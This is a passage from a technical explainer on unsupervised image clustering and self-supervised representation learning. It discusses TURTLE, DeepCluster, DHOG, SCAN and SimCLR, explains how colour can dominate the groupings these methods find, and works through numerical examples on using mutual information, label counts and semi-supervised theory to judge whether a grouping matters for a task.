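3. It adjusts the labelling so that the classifiers' combined error falls, and repeats.

Gadetsky and colleagues show that, for two classes and under simplifying assumptions, this search favours labellings with a large margin, the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest images. Putting every image in one class would give the largest margin, so they add a term that rewards using all the classes.

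On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, TURTLE reached an accuracy of 72.9%. Gadetsky and colleagues used the labels only to measure this accuracy, by matching the clusters to the true classes in the best possible way. They also compared TURTLE with CLIP's usual mode, in which a user writes a description of each class and CLIP assigns every image to the closest one. TURTLE, which uses no descriptions, did better on 15 of 26 datasets. It did badly on a dataset of car models, where a version with a smaller CLIP network scored 32.6%, compared with 62.1% for a method that was given the class names.

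The grouping with the largest margin may not match human classes. For the points (±3, ±1), the colour split has a margin of 3 and the animal split a margin of 1, so a search for the largest margin would return the colour groups. A second representation can change this result. Suppose the second network mostly ignores colour and places the same photographs at (±0.2, ±2). The colour split now has margins of 3 and 0.2, and the animal split has margins of 1 and 2. A simplified version of the objective adds up 1/margin² over the two spaces and selects the split with the lower total. The total is about 25.1 for the colour split and 1.25 for the animal split, so the animal split is selected. If both networks represented colour strongly, the colour split would be selected again.

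So the method assumes that the classes people care about are easy to separate in every representation, and that other partitions are hard to separate in at least one. *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning*, a 2026 paper that uses TURTLE's approach to help choose which images to label, traces the first half of this assumption to the insight behind HUME, TURTLE's predecessor, that human classes are generally linearly separable. Gadetsky and colleagues also restrict the labellings to simple functions of the representations. They warn that if a deeper network produced the labellings, it might find ones that capture spurious correlations instead of human classes.

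The assumption is plausible because people strongly shaped the representations. CLIP's captions are human descriptions of what matters in a picture. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that even purely visual training involves human supervision, because people chose what to photograph, centred it in the frame and decided which pictures to keep. For example, a web search for cups often returns pictures with the handle on the right. Lao also reports that DINO models, the family that includes DINOv2, became less accurate on ImageNet when their training data included more generic images that were not centred on one object.

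Other recent results also suggest that clustering performance depends more on the representation than on the algorithm. *CLUBench* (2026), a comparison of clustering methods, found that pretrained representations improved results substantially in the vast majority of cases, and that plain k-means on good representations often rivalled or beat specialised neural methods. It also warns that some test sets, such as ImageNet-10, overlap with the networks' training data. High scores on such sets are weaker evidence that a method can discover classes in unfamiliar data.

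The clustering method still makes a difference, though. Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, trained 50 small classifiers on DINOv2's representation, each of which learned to give an image and its near neighbours the same label, and combined their partitions into one. They reached 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 70.4% on ImageNet, again with the number of classes given. They believe theirs is the first fully unsupervised method to exceed 70% on ImageNet, although TURTLE had already reported 72.9%. Their claim makes sense only if TURTLE doesn't count as fully unsupervised because it uses CLIP, which was trained on captions. Lao complains about this kind of ambiguity in the word "unsupervised".

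Success also depends on the kind of class. In *VLM4Cluster* (2026), a benchmark of twelve methods, k-means scored 52.5% on ImageNet and the best method scored 68.3%. On Places, a collection of scenes, k-means scored 32.8% and the best method only 35.9%. Part of the gap between the datasets may be due to the labels, since types of scene overlap more than types of object. The gap is also consistent with the representations being best suited to pictures of single objects.

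Some successors add more human knowledge. *Hierarchical Textual Knowledge for Enhanced Image Clustering* (2026) runs TURTLE with CLIP's image representation as one space and representations enriched with textual knowledge as others. This should help when the desired classes are ones people commonly name, but it would help less with the archivist's partition by age. Whether TURTLE would divide the balanced pile by animal or by colour depends on how strongly the networks represent each.

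## Which features do self-supervised networks group by?

In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task made from unlabelled data, such as matching two altered copies of one image. Work from 2018 to 2021 suggests that networks can often solve such tasks using colour, and that they learn more about objects when training makes colour unreliable.

### Deep clustering

Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, trained a network on labels that came from its own representation. Their method, DeepCluster, repeats two steps:

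1. Compute the representation of every image and sort the representations into k clusters with k-means.
2. Treat each image's cluster number as its label, and train the network to predict these labels.

The process starts from random weights, which can work because even an untrained convolutional network responds to similar images in similar ways. A classifier trained with labels on top of such a network reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%. The process also has a trivial solution, in which every image is assigned to one cluster and the network always predicts that cluster. Caron and colleagues avoided it by splitting another cluster whenever one became empty, and by drawing training images evenly from all clusters.

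Early groupings by colour can reinforce themselves. Suppose the untrained network places the four kinds of photograph at (±1.1, ±1), with colour on the first axis and the animal on the second. K-means with two groups splits them by colour, because that leaves J = 1, while a split by animal leaves J = 1.21. Training the network to predict the colour groups then pushes them further apart but doesn't separate cats from dogs. If each round multiplies the colour coordinate by 1.5, it grows to 1.65 and then to about 2.5, and k-means splits by colour every time. If the random weights had put the photographs at (±0.9, ±1), the same process would have amplified the animal coordinate instead.

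Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues argue in *SCAN* (2020) that when a method learns the clusters and the representation together, the clusters easily form around colour, texture or contrast, because the network does not yet extract any high-level information at the start of training. They base this on how such methods work and do not measure how often it happens.

When Caron and colleagues trained DeepCluster on raw colour images, most of the filters in the network's first layer captured only colour. For their main experiments, they removed colour and increased local contrast by passing every image through a Sobel filter, a fixed operation that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels. The first layer then learned to detect edges.

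With this filter, the clusters agreed more and more with ImageNet's labels as training went on, although the training never used those labels. Many images also kept changing clusters between rounds, so the early groupings were not permanent. My example exaggerates the danger by using only two groups. DeepCluster worked best with 10,000 clusters, far more than are needed to separate colour images from greyscale ones.

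### Forcing the network to find a second grouping

Darlow and Storkey (2020) argue in *DHOG* that removing colour in advance treats only a symptom. They started from invariant information clustering (IIC), which makes two copies of each image and randomly alters each one, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours. Training treats these alterations, called augmentations, as leaving the image's identity unchanged. IIC trains a network to assign clusters so that the mutual information between the two copies' clusters is as high as possible.

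If the augmentations change neither colour status nor the animal, splitting the balanced pile by colour is as good a solution as splitting it by animal, because each gives 1 bit of mutual information between the copies. Darlow and Storkey argue that gradient descent, which trains a network in small steps that each reduce the error, tends to settle on whichever solution is easier to compute. Average colour takes very little processing, whereas the type of object takes a lot.

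A suitable augmentation can make colour less informative than the animal. Darlow and Storkey converted each copy to greyscale with probability 0.5. Both copies of a colour photograph then stay in colour only a quarter of the time. The colour status of one copy gives only about 0.07 bits about that of the other, while the animal still gives 1 bit. But other easy features, such as simple patterns, survive the augmentation, and a user can't list them all beforehand.

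DHOG therefore lets the network find an easy grouping and then trains it to find a different one. The network has eight outputs, each producing its own partition. Training raises the mutual information between the two copies' clusters at every output, as in IIC, but also lowers the mutual information between each output's partition and those of the earlier outputs. This resembles non-redundant clustering, except that the partition to avoid comes from the network itself. At the end, DHOG keeps the output whose clusters agree best between copies, which requires no labels.

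Darlow and Storkey first tried this on four clouds of points with two clusters allowed, much like the four kinds of photograph. Without the penalty for similar partitions, all outputs produced the same split. With it, they produced different ones. On real images, the penalty changed the average accuracy as follows:

| Dataset | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 66.6% |
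| CIFAR-100-20 (20 broad classes) | 20.2% | 26.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.3% | 45.8% |
| STL-10 (ten classes of object) | 38.7% | 48.3% |
| CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10) | 41.7% | 37.7% |

The improvement on house numbers is large but unreliable, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points over three runs. On STL-10, the published result for the original IIC was 59.8%, well above either figure. On CINIC-10, the penalty made the result worse, although one of the eight outputs reached 43.1%. That output was a better partition, but the rule for choosing among the outputs without labels did not select it.

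The evidence that the easy groupings followed colour is mostly visual. The images that an early output assigned most confidently to a cluster looked alike in colour or simple pattern, and one cluster could be described as "mostly blue background". A later output grouped more varied images together. Darlow and Storkey did not measure how closely either grouping followed colour.

### Learning the representation before clustering

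SCAN separates feature learning from clustering, which DeepCluster combines. It first trains a network on a self-supervised task and finds each image's nearest neighbours in the resulting representation. It then trains a classifier to put every image in the same cluster as its neighbours, with an extra loss term that spreads the images over all clusters. Finally, it trains on the most confident assignments, using them as labels.

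For the first step, Van Gansbeke and colleagues mainly used SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. They reported these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| K-means on pixels | 22.9% |
| DeepCluster | 37.4% |
| IIC | 61.7% |
| K-means on SimCLR's representation | 65.9% |
| SCAN | 87.6% |
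| Training with labels | 93.8% |

So plain k-means on a good representation did better than both older methods. The comparison isn't exact, since the older figures come from other papers and some of those methods trained and tested on the whole dataset.

In a second experiment, Van Gansbeke and colleagues dropped the neighbours and only required each image to share a cluster with its own augmented copies. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.3%, compared with 79.3% when they used five neighbours per image. An image and its augmented copy may share a colour scheme, a background and a pose, and the classifier could group images by any of these. Two different photographs of cats share fewer of these features, so a classifier that has to group them together is less able to rely on them.

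This helps only if the neighbours show the same kind of object. If the representation put greyscale cats next to greyscale dogs, SCAN would reproduce the colour groups more neatly than before. The choice of self-supervised task matters a great deal. When the task was to predict how far an image had been rotated, k-means on the resulting representation reached only 27.1%.

SCAN's design remains in use, for instance in the ensemble by Baydar and Akbas.

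Van Gansbeke and colleagues thought a network probably couldn't solve a task like SimCLR's by encoding only colour, but SimCLR's developers were less confident of that.

### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise which images are altered copies of the same original. SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two augmented copies of each. The network turns each copy into a representation, and a small additional network, which SimCLR discards after training, turns that into a vector z. For a copy i whose partner is j, the loss is

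ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The sum runs over all 2N − 1 other copies, including the partner. The fraction is a kind of probability that the network picks the right partner, so the loss is low when zᵢ is close to zⱼ and far from everything else. The temperature τ is a constant, and a small value makes the loss concentrate on the copies most similar to i.

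SimCLR's default batch contains 4,096 images, with two altered copies of each. Each copy must be matched to the other copy of the same image from among 8,191 candidates, which takes at most about 13 bits of information. The loss doesn't depend on what that information is about, as long as both copies contain it.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that most crops of one image have a similar distribution of colours, and that histograms of pixel intensities alone are enough to tell images apart. If cropping is the only change made to the images, a network could therefore match crops of the same image by comparing their histograms, without recognising anything the crops show.

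In their experiments, networks trained with only one type of augmentation identified the pairs almost perfectly but still learned poor representations. Combining augmentations made the matching harder and the representations dramatically better, and the pairing of random crops with colour distortion stood out. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues present the colour shortcut as a conjecture about why. They tested it further by varying the strength of the distortion, and compared the results with those of a network trained on labels:

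| Strength of colour distortion | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |

The SimCLR column gives the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted on a network's representation to test what it contains. Stronger distortion helped SimCLR and slightly harmed the supervised network. This difference fits the conjecture. Training with labels already penalises a network for relying on colour where colour doesn't predict the class, so distorting the colours mainly destroys information the supervised network could have used. SimCLR has no labels, so it needs the distortion to discourage it from relying on colour.

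### How easy features suppress others

Knowing only whether a photograph is in colour is not enough to minimise the contrastive loss. In the balanced pile, it rules out half of the candidates and lowers the loss by at most about log 2, or 0.69. Knowing the animal rules out half of the remainder and lowers the loss by the same amount again, so a network would gain from learning both. A full colour histogram, however, can identify the individual photograph. Once the network can use the histogram to find the partner, recognising the animal hardly lowers the loss any further.

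Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested this effect, called feature suppression, with images whose features they could control. In one dataset, they gave each image a random number, written as bits in extra channels next to red, green and blue. The augmentations didn't change these channels, so both copies of an image had the same number. A few bits were enough to ruin what the network learned about the image itself. Larger batches didn't solve the problem, because each additional bit multiplies the batch size needed. The extra bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. One plausible reason is that it can't reconstruct the picture from the random number.

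Another dataset placed two handwritten digits on one canvas. The first digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the second varied in size between runs. Linear probes then measured how well the representation captured the first digit:

| Width of the second digit | Accuracy on the first digit |
|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% |

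An untrained network scored 16.5%, so the large digit had almost completely suppressed the small one. A supervised network still recognised the small digit with 99.0% accuracy. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the worst result to 39.9% but did not change the trend. SimCLR worked on images with eight digits of equal size, so having several objects in an image was not in itself a problem.

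Chen, Luo and Li printed digits over ImageNet photographs and found that using a greater variety of digits made the network better at reading digits but much worse at recognising objects. They concede that their images are not fully realistic. The experiments show that one feature can almost completely suppress another, but not how common this is in ordinary photographs. CLIP later showed a related problem, a tendency to rely on words written in a picture.

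Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, showed that better optimisation would not remove the problem. Under the idealised assumption that features are independent and evenly distributed, they proved that a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it represents a given feature or ignores it completely. They also trained 33 networks on artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Networks with a lower contrastive loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture.

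Making the task harder reversed the preference. With a low temperature, or with comparison images chosen for their similarity, the networks represented shape and texture well and colour badly. Robinson and colleagues explain this with a second theorem. If all the images in a comparison have the same colour, colour can't help the network find the partner, and a network that minimises the loss on such comparisons discards colour. Hard comparisons therefore teach the network new features but make it lose ones it had.

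Their remedy, implicit feature modification, is meant to avoid this exchange. It computes the loss a second time after subtracting a small amount ε from the similarity of the partner and adding ε to the similarity of every other copy. This has the same effect as shifting the representations in the direction that makes the partner hardest to find. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the shift reduces the partner's odds against any other copy by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A network that already has an easy way to match the pairs can then still lower its loss by learning further features. Training uses the average of the ordinary and modified losses.

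On the artificial images, this improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. The gains on real images were modest. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, the representation explained 0.62 of the variance in one measure of lung function, up from 0.57. The standard training already included colour distortion, which may have left less suppression to remove.

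### An augmentation graph with four nodes

HaoChen and colleagues (2021) described contrastive learning as a problem about a graph. Its nodes are augmented copies, and an edge between two copies has a weight equal to the probability that they come up as a pair from the same original. They proposed a variant of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse, the spectral contrastive loss:

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

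Here f(x) is the representation of a copy, x⁺ is its partner, x⁻ is an unrelated copy, and E is an average. The first term rewards similarity between partners, and the second penalises similarity between unrelated copies. HaoChen and colleagues proved that minimising this loss amounts to finding the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the graph's normalised matrix of edge weights. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values on the nodes that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

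The running example needs only four nodes if one treats all copies of the same kind as identical. Suppose that two copies of one photograph differ in colour status with probability p and in the animal they appear to show with probability q, and never in both. The second kind of change can happen because a close crop of brown fur might come from a cat or a dog. From any node, the edges then have these weights:

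- 1 − p − q to itself
- p to the same animal with the other colour status
- q to the other animal with the same colour status
- 0 to the node that differs in both

Now give colour copies the value +1 and greyscale ones −1. A colour copy's partner has the value +1 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, so its average value is 1 − 2p. This is the eigenvalue of the colour pattern. The others follow in the same way:

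| Pattern | Eigenvalue | p = 0, q = 0.2 | p = 0.05, q = 0.2 | p = 0.3, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour against greyscale | 1 − 2p | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Cats against dogs | 1 − 2q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Crosswise | 1 − 2p − 2q | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

A pattern with eigenvalue λ and strength s in the representation contributes s⁴ − 2λs² to the loss. Under gradient descent from a small starting value, its strength initially grows at a rate proportional to λ and then settles at √λ. When p is smaller than q, the network therefore learns the colour split before the animal split, and it learns only the colour split if the representation has room for just one pattern besides the constant one.

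Even if there is room for both features, the difference between p and q affects the clusters. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, the four kinds of photograph end up at about (±0.95, ±0.77). Splitting them by colour gives J = 0.6 and splitting them by animal gives J = 0.9, so k-means groups them by colour. If p is raised to 0.3, k-means groups them by animal instead.

Without any augmentation that changes colour status, p is 0. No edge then connects a colour photograph to a greyscale one, so the graph splits into two disconnected halves and the colour pattern has the highest possible eigenvalue, 1. The animal and crosswise patterns have equal eigenvalues, so the loss is the same whether colour cats are grouped with greyscale cats or with greyscale dogs. Greyscale augmentation therefore weakens the colour pattern and adds the edges that connect colour cats to greyscale cats.

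Real greyscale conversion can turn colour photographs grey but cannot turn grey ones into colour. If each copy of a colour photograph becomes grey with probability g and, independently, the apparent animal differs between two copies with probability q, the eigenvalue of the colour pattern in the balanced pile is (1 − g)/(1 + g). SimCLR uses g = 0.2, which gives 0.67, so the animal pattern comes first only if q is below one in six. DHOG uses g = 0.5, which gives 0.33 and raises that limit to one in three. Small crops make q larger, and SimCLR's crops can cover as little as 8% of an image.

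Treating similar copies as identical is a strong assumption. Robinson and colleagues assume the opposite, that copies of different photographs never coincide. The graph then has a separate component for each photograph, so splits of the photographs by colour, animal or any arbitrary rule all have eigenvalue 1. This agrees with their theorem that the loss alone doesn't determine which features a network learns. In practice, the network's design influences which copies count as similar. Robinson and colleagues found that a linear probe could already read colour well from an untrained network.

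### The cost of hiding colour

The choice of augmentations reflects assumptions about which features matter for the task. Darlow and Storkey describe augmentations as changes that preserve the class, and note that different lighting won't turn a dog into a cat. Someone who adds greyscale conversion is training the network to treat colour as irrelevant, without labelling any images.

Discarding colour is wrong for some tasks. An archivist separating old prints from recent ones needs the difference between colour and greyscale, and someone sorting ripe fruit from unripe needs the colours themselves. With greyscale conversion at SimCLR's rate, the colour pattern still has an eigenvalue of 0.67, so a large representation may well retain it. DeepCluster's Sobel filter removes colour from every input, so its representation cannot retain the pattern.

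Experiments show signs of this trade-off. A linear probe on DeepCluster's first layer reached 12.9% accuracy on ImageNet, while several rival methods reached about 18%, and Caron and colleagues attributed the gap to the missing colour. Robinson and colleagues found more direct evidence with artificial images, where the settings that favoured shape and texture made colour harder to read.

Results on other datasets are harder to interpret. On a collection of bird species, a linear probe on SimCLR's representation scored 37.4%, compared with 53.7% for a supervised network. It is unclear whether colour distortion during training caused this gap. Plumage colour helps identify birds, but the supervised network was trained with the same distortion. The gap was also just as large for car models (50.3% against 66.7%), which paint colour does little to identify. A fair test would train the same network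 with and without colour distortion and compare the two on tasks that need colour.

CLIP also uses a contrastive loss, but it pairs each image with its caption instead of an altered copy. A feature helps CLIP match an image to its caption only if it is related to what people write, and captions mention cats and dogs far more often than whether a photograph is in colour. CLIP should therefore tend to group the balanced pile by animal. High scores on ImageNet do not test this, because ImageNet's images are labelled only by object. Clevr-4 allows a more direct comparison because the same images have four valid groupings.

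## How do labelled examples show that a grouping is irrelevant to the task?

When a grouping is irrelevant to the task, the classes occur in the same proportions in every cluster, and labelled examples can show whether they do. Ten labels are often enough to rule out a strong link between clusters and classes, but ruling out a weak one takes hundreds. Many methods also use labels to name the clusters, which fails when the clusters are based on an irrelevant feature such as colour.

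### Counting labelled photographs

Suppose an algorithm has split a large pile of photographs into a colour cluster and a greyscale cluster. The user picks 200 of the photographs at random, labels them, and counts how many of each animal fall into each cluster. The mutual information between cluster and label, estimated from these counts, is

I = Σ p(c, y) log₂ [ p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y)) ]

where p(c, y) is the share of labelled photographs that are in cluster c and have label y, and p(c) and p(y) are the overall shares of that cluster and that label. This is the same quantity as H(Y) − H(Y | F), written so that each cell of the table contributes one term.

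If all four counts are 50, each p(c, y) is 0.25, and so is each product p(c) p(y). Every ratio is then 1, every logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is zero. If the clusters agree with the labels on 180 of the 200 photographs, the calculation is:

| Cell | Count | Share | Ratio | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour cats | 90 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.382 |
| Colour dogs | 10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.116 |
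| Greyscale cats | 10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.116 |
| Greyscale dogs | 90 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.382 |

The total is 0.53 bits, the same as for the kennel club pile. Cluster names are arbitrary, so 10% agreement with the labels is as informative as 90%. The formula gives both the same value because swapping the two clusters doesn't change the sum.

### How many labels are enough?

If a split matches the labels 90% of the time, the probability that exactly five of ten randomly chosen examples match is 252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.0015. If colour and animal are unrelated, the probability is 252 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.25. Five matches in ten are therefore about 165 times as likely with an unrelated split as with the 90% split. An unrelated split gives four to six matches in 66% of samples, compared with 1.3% for the 90% split.

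Weak links take far more labels. To tell an agreement rate q from 50%, a user needs about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − 0.5)²

labels. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the link if it exists.

| Agreement | Mutual information in bits | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | about 10 |
| 70% | 0.12 | about 47 |
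| 60% | 0.029 | about 190 |
| 55% | 0.007 | about 780 |
| 51% | 0.0003 | about 19,600 |

No number of labels can prove that the link between cluster and animal is exactly zero. With 200 labels split equally among the four combinations of cluster and animal, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from 43% to 57%, so the mutual information could be as high as 0.014 bits. That is negligible for most purposes, since someone guessing the animal from the cluster would be right at most 57% of the time.

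### Why small samples overstate the link

Mutual information estimated from a small sample is too high on average. The estimate can't be negative, so chance differences between the counts always push it up. Suppose the user labels five cats and five dogs, and five of these ten photographs are in colour. The four counts must be whole numbers, so the most even result possible is 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives 0.029 bits. The average over all ways of assigning the labels to the ten photographs is 0.086 bits.

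For larger samples, the bias for independent variables is approximately (r − 1)(k − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where r is the number of clusters, k the number of classes and n the number of labels. With 200 labels and two classes, this is 0.004 bits for two clusters and 0.07 bits for twenty. If every labelled photograph were in its own cluster, the estimate would be the full 1 bit, whatever the clusters were based on.

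A permutation test corrects for this. The user keeps the clusters fixed, shuffles the labels among the photographs, recalculates the mutual information, and repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks any link between labels and clusters but preserves the number of cats and the size of each cluster. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least as much mutual information as the real labels.

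In the sample of ten, suppose that four of the five colour photographs show cats and four of the five greyscale ones show dogs. The clusters agree with the labels 80% of the time, and the estimated mutual information is 0.28 bits. But 52 of the 252 possible arrangements of the labels give an estimate at least that high, so the p-value is 0.21. With 200 labels and 60% agreement, the estimate is only 0.029 bits, but fewer than 1% of shuffles give an estimate that high, whereas every arrangement in the sample of ten does.

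A high p-value doesn't show that a grouping is irrelevant, because a small sample can produce one even when the grouping and the labels are moderately related. The confidence interval for their agreement is more informative. The test also assumes that the user chose the partition without using the same labels. Someone who tests 20 partitions unrelated to the labels at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

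### A feature that helps only in combination

Like the position of the stars and moons, colour can give zero bits alone and still help in combination with another feature. Suppose the 200 labelled photographs come from two albums. The owner of album A used colour film for cats and black-and-white film for dogs, and the owner of album B did the opposite:

| | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Album A | 50 cats | 50 dogs |
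| Album B | 50 dogs | 50 cats |

Half of the colour photographs show cats, and so do half of the photographs in each album, so colour alone and album alone each give zero bits about the animal. Together they determine it completely, which is 1 bit. This pattern is called an exclusive or, because a photograph shows a cat if it is in colour or comes from album B, but not both. The crosswise grouping, which seemed useless before, separates the two albums here.

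The user can find such a pattern by making a separate table for each album. This works if the user suspects the right second feature. With 20 other yes-or-no features, there are over a million combinations of values, and 200 labels can't fill a table for each. A more practical test is to train one classifier with colour and one without, and compare their accuracy on labelled photographs that neither was trained on. This test can still miss a combination if the classifier can't learn it.

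### Independence that holds only in the sample

A result from one collection may not apply to another. For example, if all future photographs come from album A, every colour photograph will show a cat, even though colour gave zero bits of information about the label in the labelled sample.

The way the user selects photographs to label can also hide a link. In the kennel club pile, where the colour clusters agree with the animals on 90% of the photographs, a user might label 20 of each of the four kinds to make sure that all are represented. Every count in the table would then be 20, and the mutual information would be zero. But the user fixed these counts in advance, so they don't show how common each kind is. Labelling a random sample avoids this problem.

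### Using labels to name the clusters

Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. An algorithm can use the labels as constraints that certain photographs belong together, or to change how it measures distance. The simplest method clusters all the data, then uses the labelled points to assign a class to each cluster. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) describes this method as one of the earliest forms of semi-supervised learning.

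This relies on the cluster assumption, which holds that items in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes lies where there are few data points. For example, a handwritten shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which few people write. Chapelle and colleagues explain that unlabelled data can help only if the distribution of the inputs, p(x), carries information about how labels depend on inputs, p(y | x). Otherwise, unlabelled data are useless and may even mislead.

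In the 1990s, Castelli and Cover worked out how much each kind of example is worth when the assumption holds perfectly. Their learner knows the distributions of the two classes, p₁ and p₂, but not which class is which, or what share η of the data belongs to the first. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, state the result for u unlabelled and l labelled examples as

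P(error) − P(best) = O(1/u) + exp(−Dl + o(l))

D = −log [ 2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(p₁(x) p₂(x)) dx ]

where P(best) is the error of the best possible classifier. The result requires u to grow much faster than l. The integral measures how much the two classes overlap. For two equally common classes that follow bell curves with variance 1 and means 4 units apart, D is 4²/8 = 2, so each additional label shrinks the second term by a factor of about e², or 7.4. Doubling the unlabelled examples only halves the first term. In this sense labels are exponentially more valuable, because the unlabelled data have already determined the boundary and the labels only have to settle which side is which.

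### When the clusters are colour groups

Castelli and Cover's result assumes that each component of the data is one class, so it does not apply to colour clusters. In the balanced pile, the colour and greyscale clusters are each half cats.

Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, calculated how many labels a majority vote needs when clusters match the classes only roughly. The answer depends on the gap Δ, which is the share of a cluster's own class minus the share of the next most common one, in the cluster where this difference is smallest. With two classes and a 95% guarantee, about 23/Δ² labels per cluster are enough:

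| Share of the main class in each cluster | Gap | Labels per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 36 |
| 55% | 0.1 | about 2,300 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The guarantee is cautious. At 90%, five labels in each cluster already name both clusters correctly 98% of the time.

Five labels produce a majority even when the cluster is half cats and half dogs. In such a cluster, at least four of the five labels agree 37.5% of the time, which looks convincing. The user may then call the colour cluster "cats" and the greyscale one "dogs", which mislabels half of the photographs. A user who keeps only the majority label also discards the minority labels, which are the evidence that the cluster is mixed.

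Dividing the photographs into more clusters can help. Chapelle and colleagues point out that the cluster assumption doesn't require each class to form a single cluster. If an algorithm finds four clusters, one for each kind of photograph, each cluster is pure, so one label is enough to name it. The average number of random labels needed to reach every cluster follows from the coupon collector's problem, which Dan and colleagues use as a benchmark. For four clusters of equal size, it is 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 8.3.

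Real photographs differ in many more ways than colour. If ten yes-or-no features each divide the photographs as clearly as the animal does, pure clusters require 2¹¹ = 2,048 groups, and getting at least one label in every group means labelling about 16,800 randomly chosen photographs on average. With that many labels, it would be easier to train a classifier on them directly.

### How unlabelled data can make a classifier worse

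Cozman et al. (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, show that unlabelled examples can raise a classifier's error even when more labelled examples would lower it. They attribute this to bias. When the model is wrong, unlabelled data can move the fitted model further from the best classifier.

The four kinds of photograph at (±3, ±1) give a simple example, with colour on the first axis and animal on the second. Suppose the user fits a Gaussian mixture with one component for cats and one for dogs, each with variance 1 in both directions. This model is wrong, because each animal really forms two separate groups. For a labelled photograph, the likelihood counts only the component of its own animal. For an unlabelled one, it adds up both. Leaving out a constant, the average log-likelihoods in nats for two possible choices of centres are:

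| Centres of the components | Labelled photograph | Unlabelled photograph |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, −1), by animal | −5.2 | −5.1 |
| (3, 0) and (−3, 0), by colour | −10.2 | −1.2 |

A model trained on only 12 labelled photographs, three of each kind, places its centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and sorts the whole pile correctly. When the other 388 photographs are added without labels, the best fit moves very close to the colour split, and the classifier is right only half of the time. Each labelled photograph favours the split by animal by 5 nats, for a total of 60, but each unlabelled one favours the split by colour by about 3.9, for a total of about 1,500.

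The user could prevent this by giving the unlabelled photographs less weight or by allowing two components for each animal. Chapelle and colleagues mention that researchers extended mixture models in this way during the 1990s.

A small error in the model does less damage. Sinha and Belkin studied a model that differs from the true class distributions by a small amount ε. The excess error falls exponentially with the number of labels, l, until it is about as large as ε. After that, more unlabelled data don't help. More labels help only if the learner switches to a method that doesn't rely on the model, and the excess error then shrinks at a rate of 1/√l.

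### Conditions under which unlabelled data help

Singh, Nowak and Zhu, in *Unlabeled data*, show that unlabelled data can help when they reveal clusters that the labelled examples are too sparse to show. Suppose two clusters in a unit square are separated by a gap 0.03 wide. A hundred labelled points lie roughly 0.1 apart, too far to reveal the gap, but ten thousand unlabelled points lie about 0.01 apart and can reveal it. If the gap were 0.3 wide, the labelled points would show it too, and if it were 0.001 wide, neither sample would. These figures ignore constants. For predicting a continuous quantity in two dimensions, the paper's guarantee assumes far more than n⁴ unlabelled points for n labelled ones, which means far more than 100 million for n = 100.

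For two classes, the improvement can be exponential if one class is more likely than the other everywhere in the first cluster and less likely everywhere in the second. Colour clusters don't meet this condition, since each contains regions of cats and regions of dogs. For continuous quantities, however, Singh and colleagues analyse a method that fits a separate function within each cluster instead of giving the whole cluster one label. For photographs, this would mean training one classifier for colour and another for greyscale, each on half of the labels. That wastes some labels, but it is much safer than labelling each cluster by majority vote.

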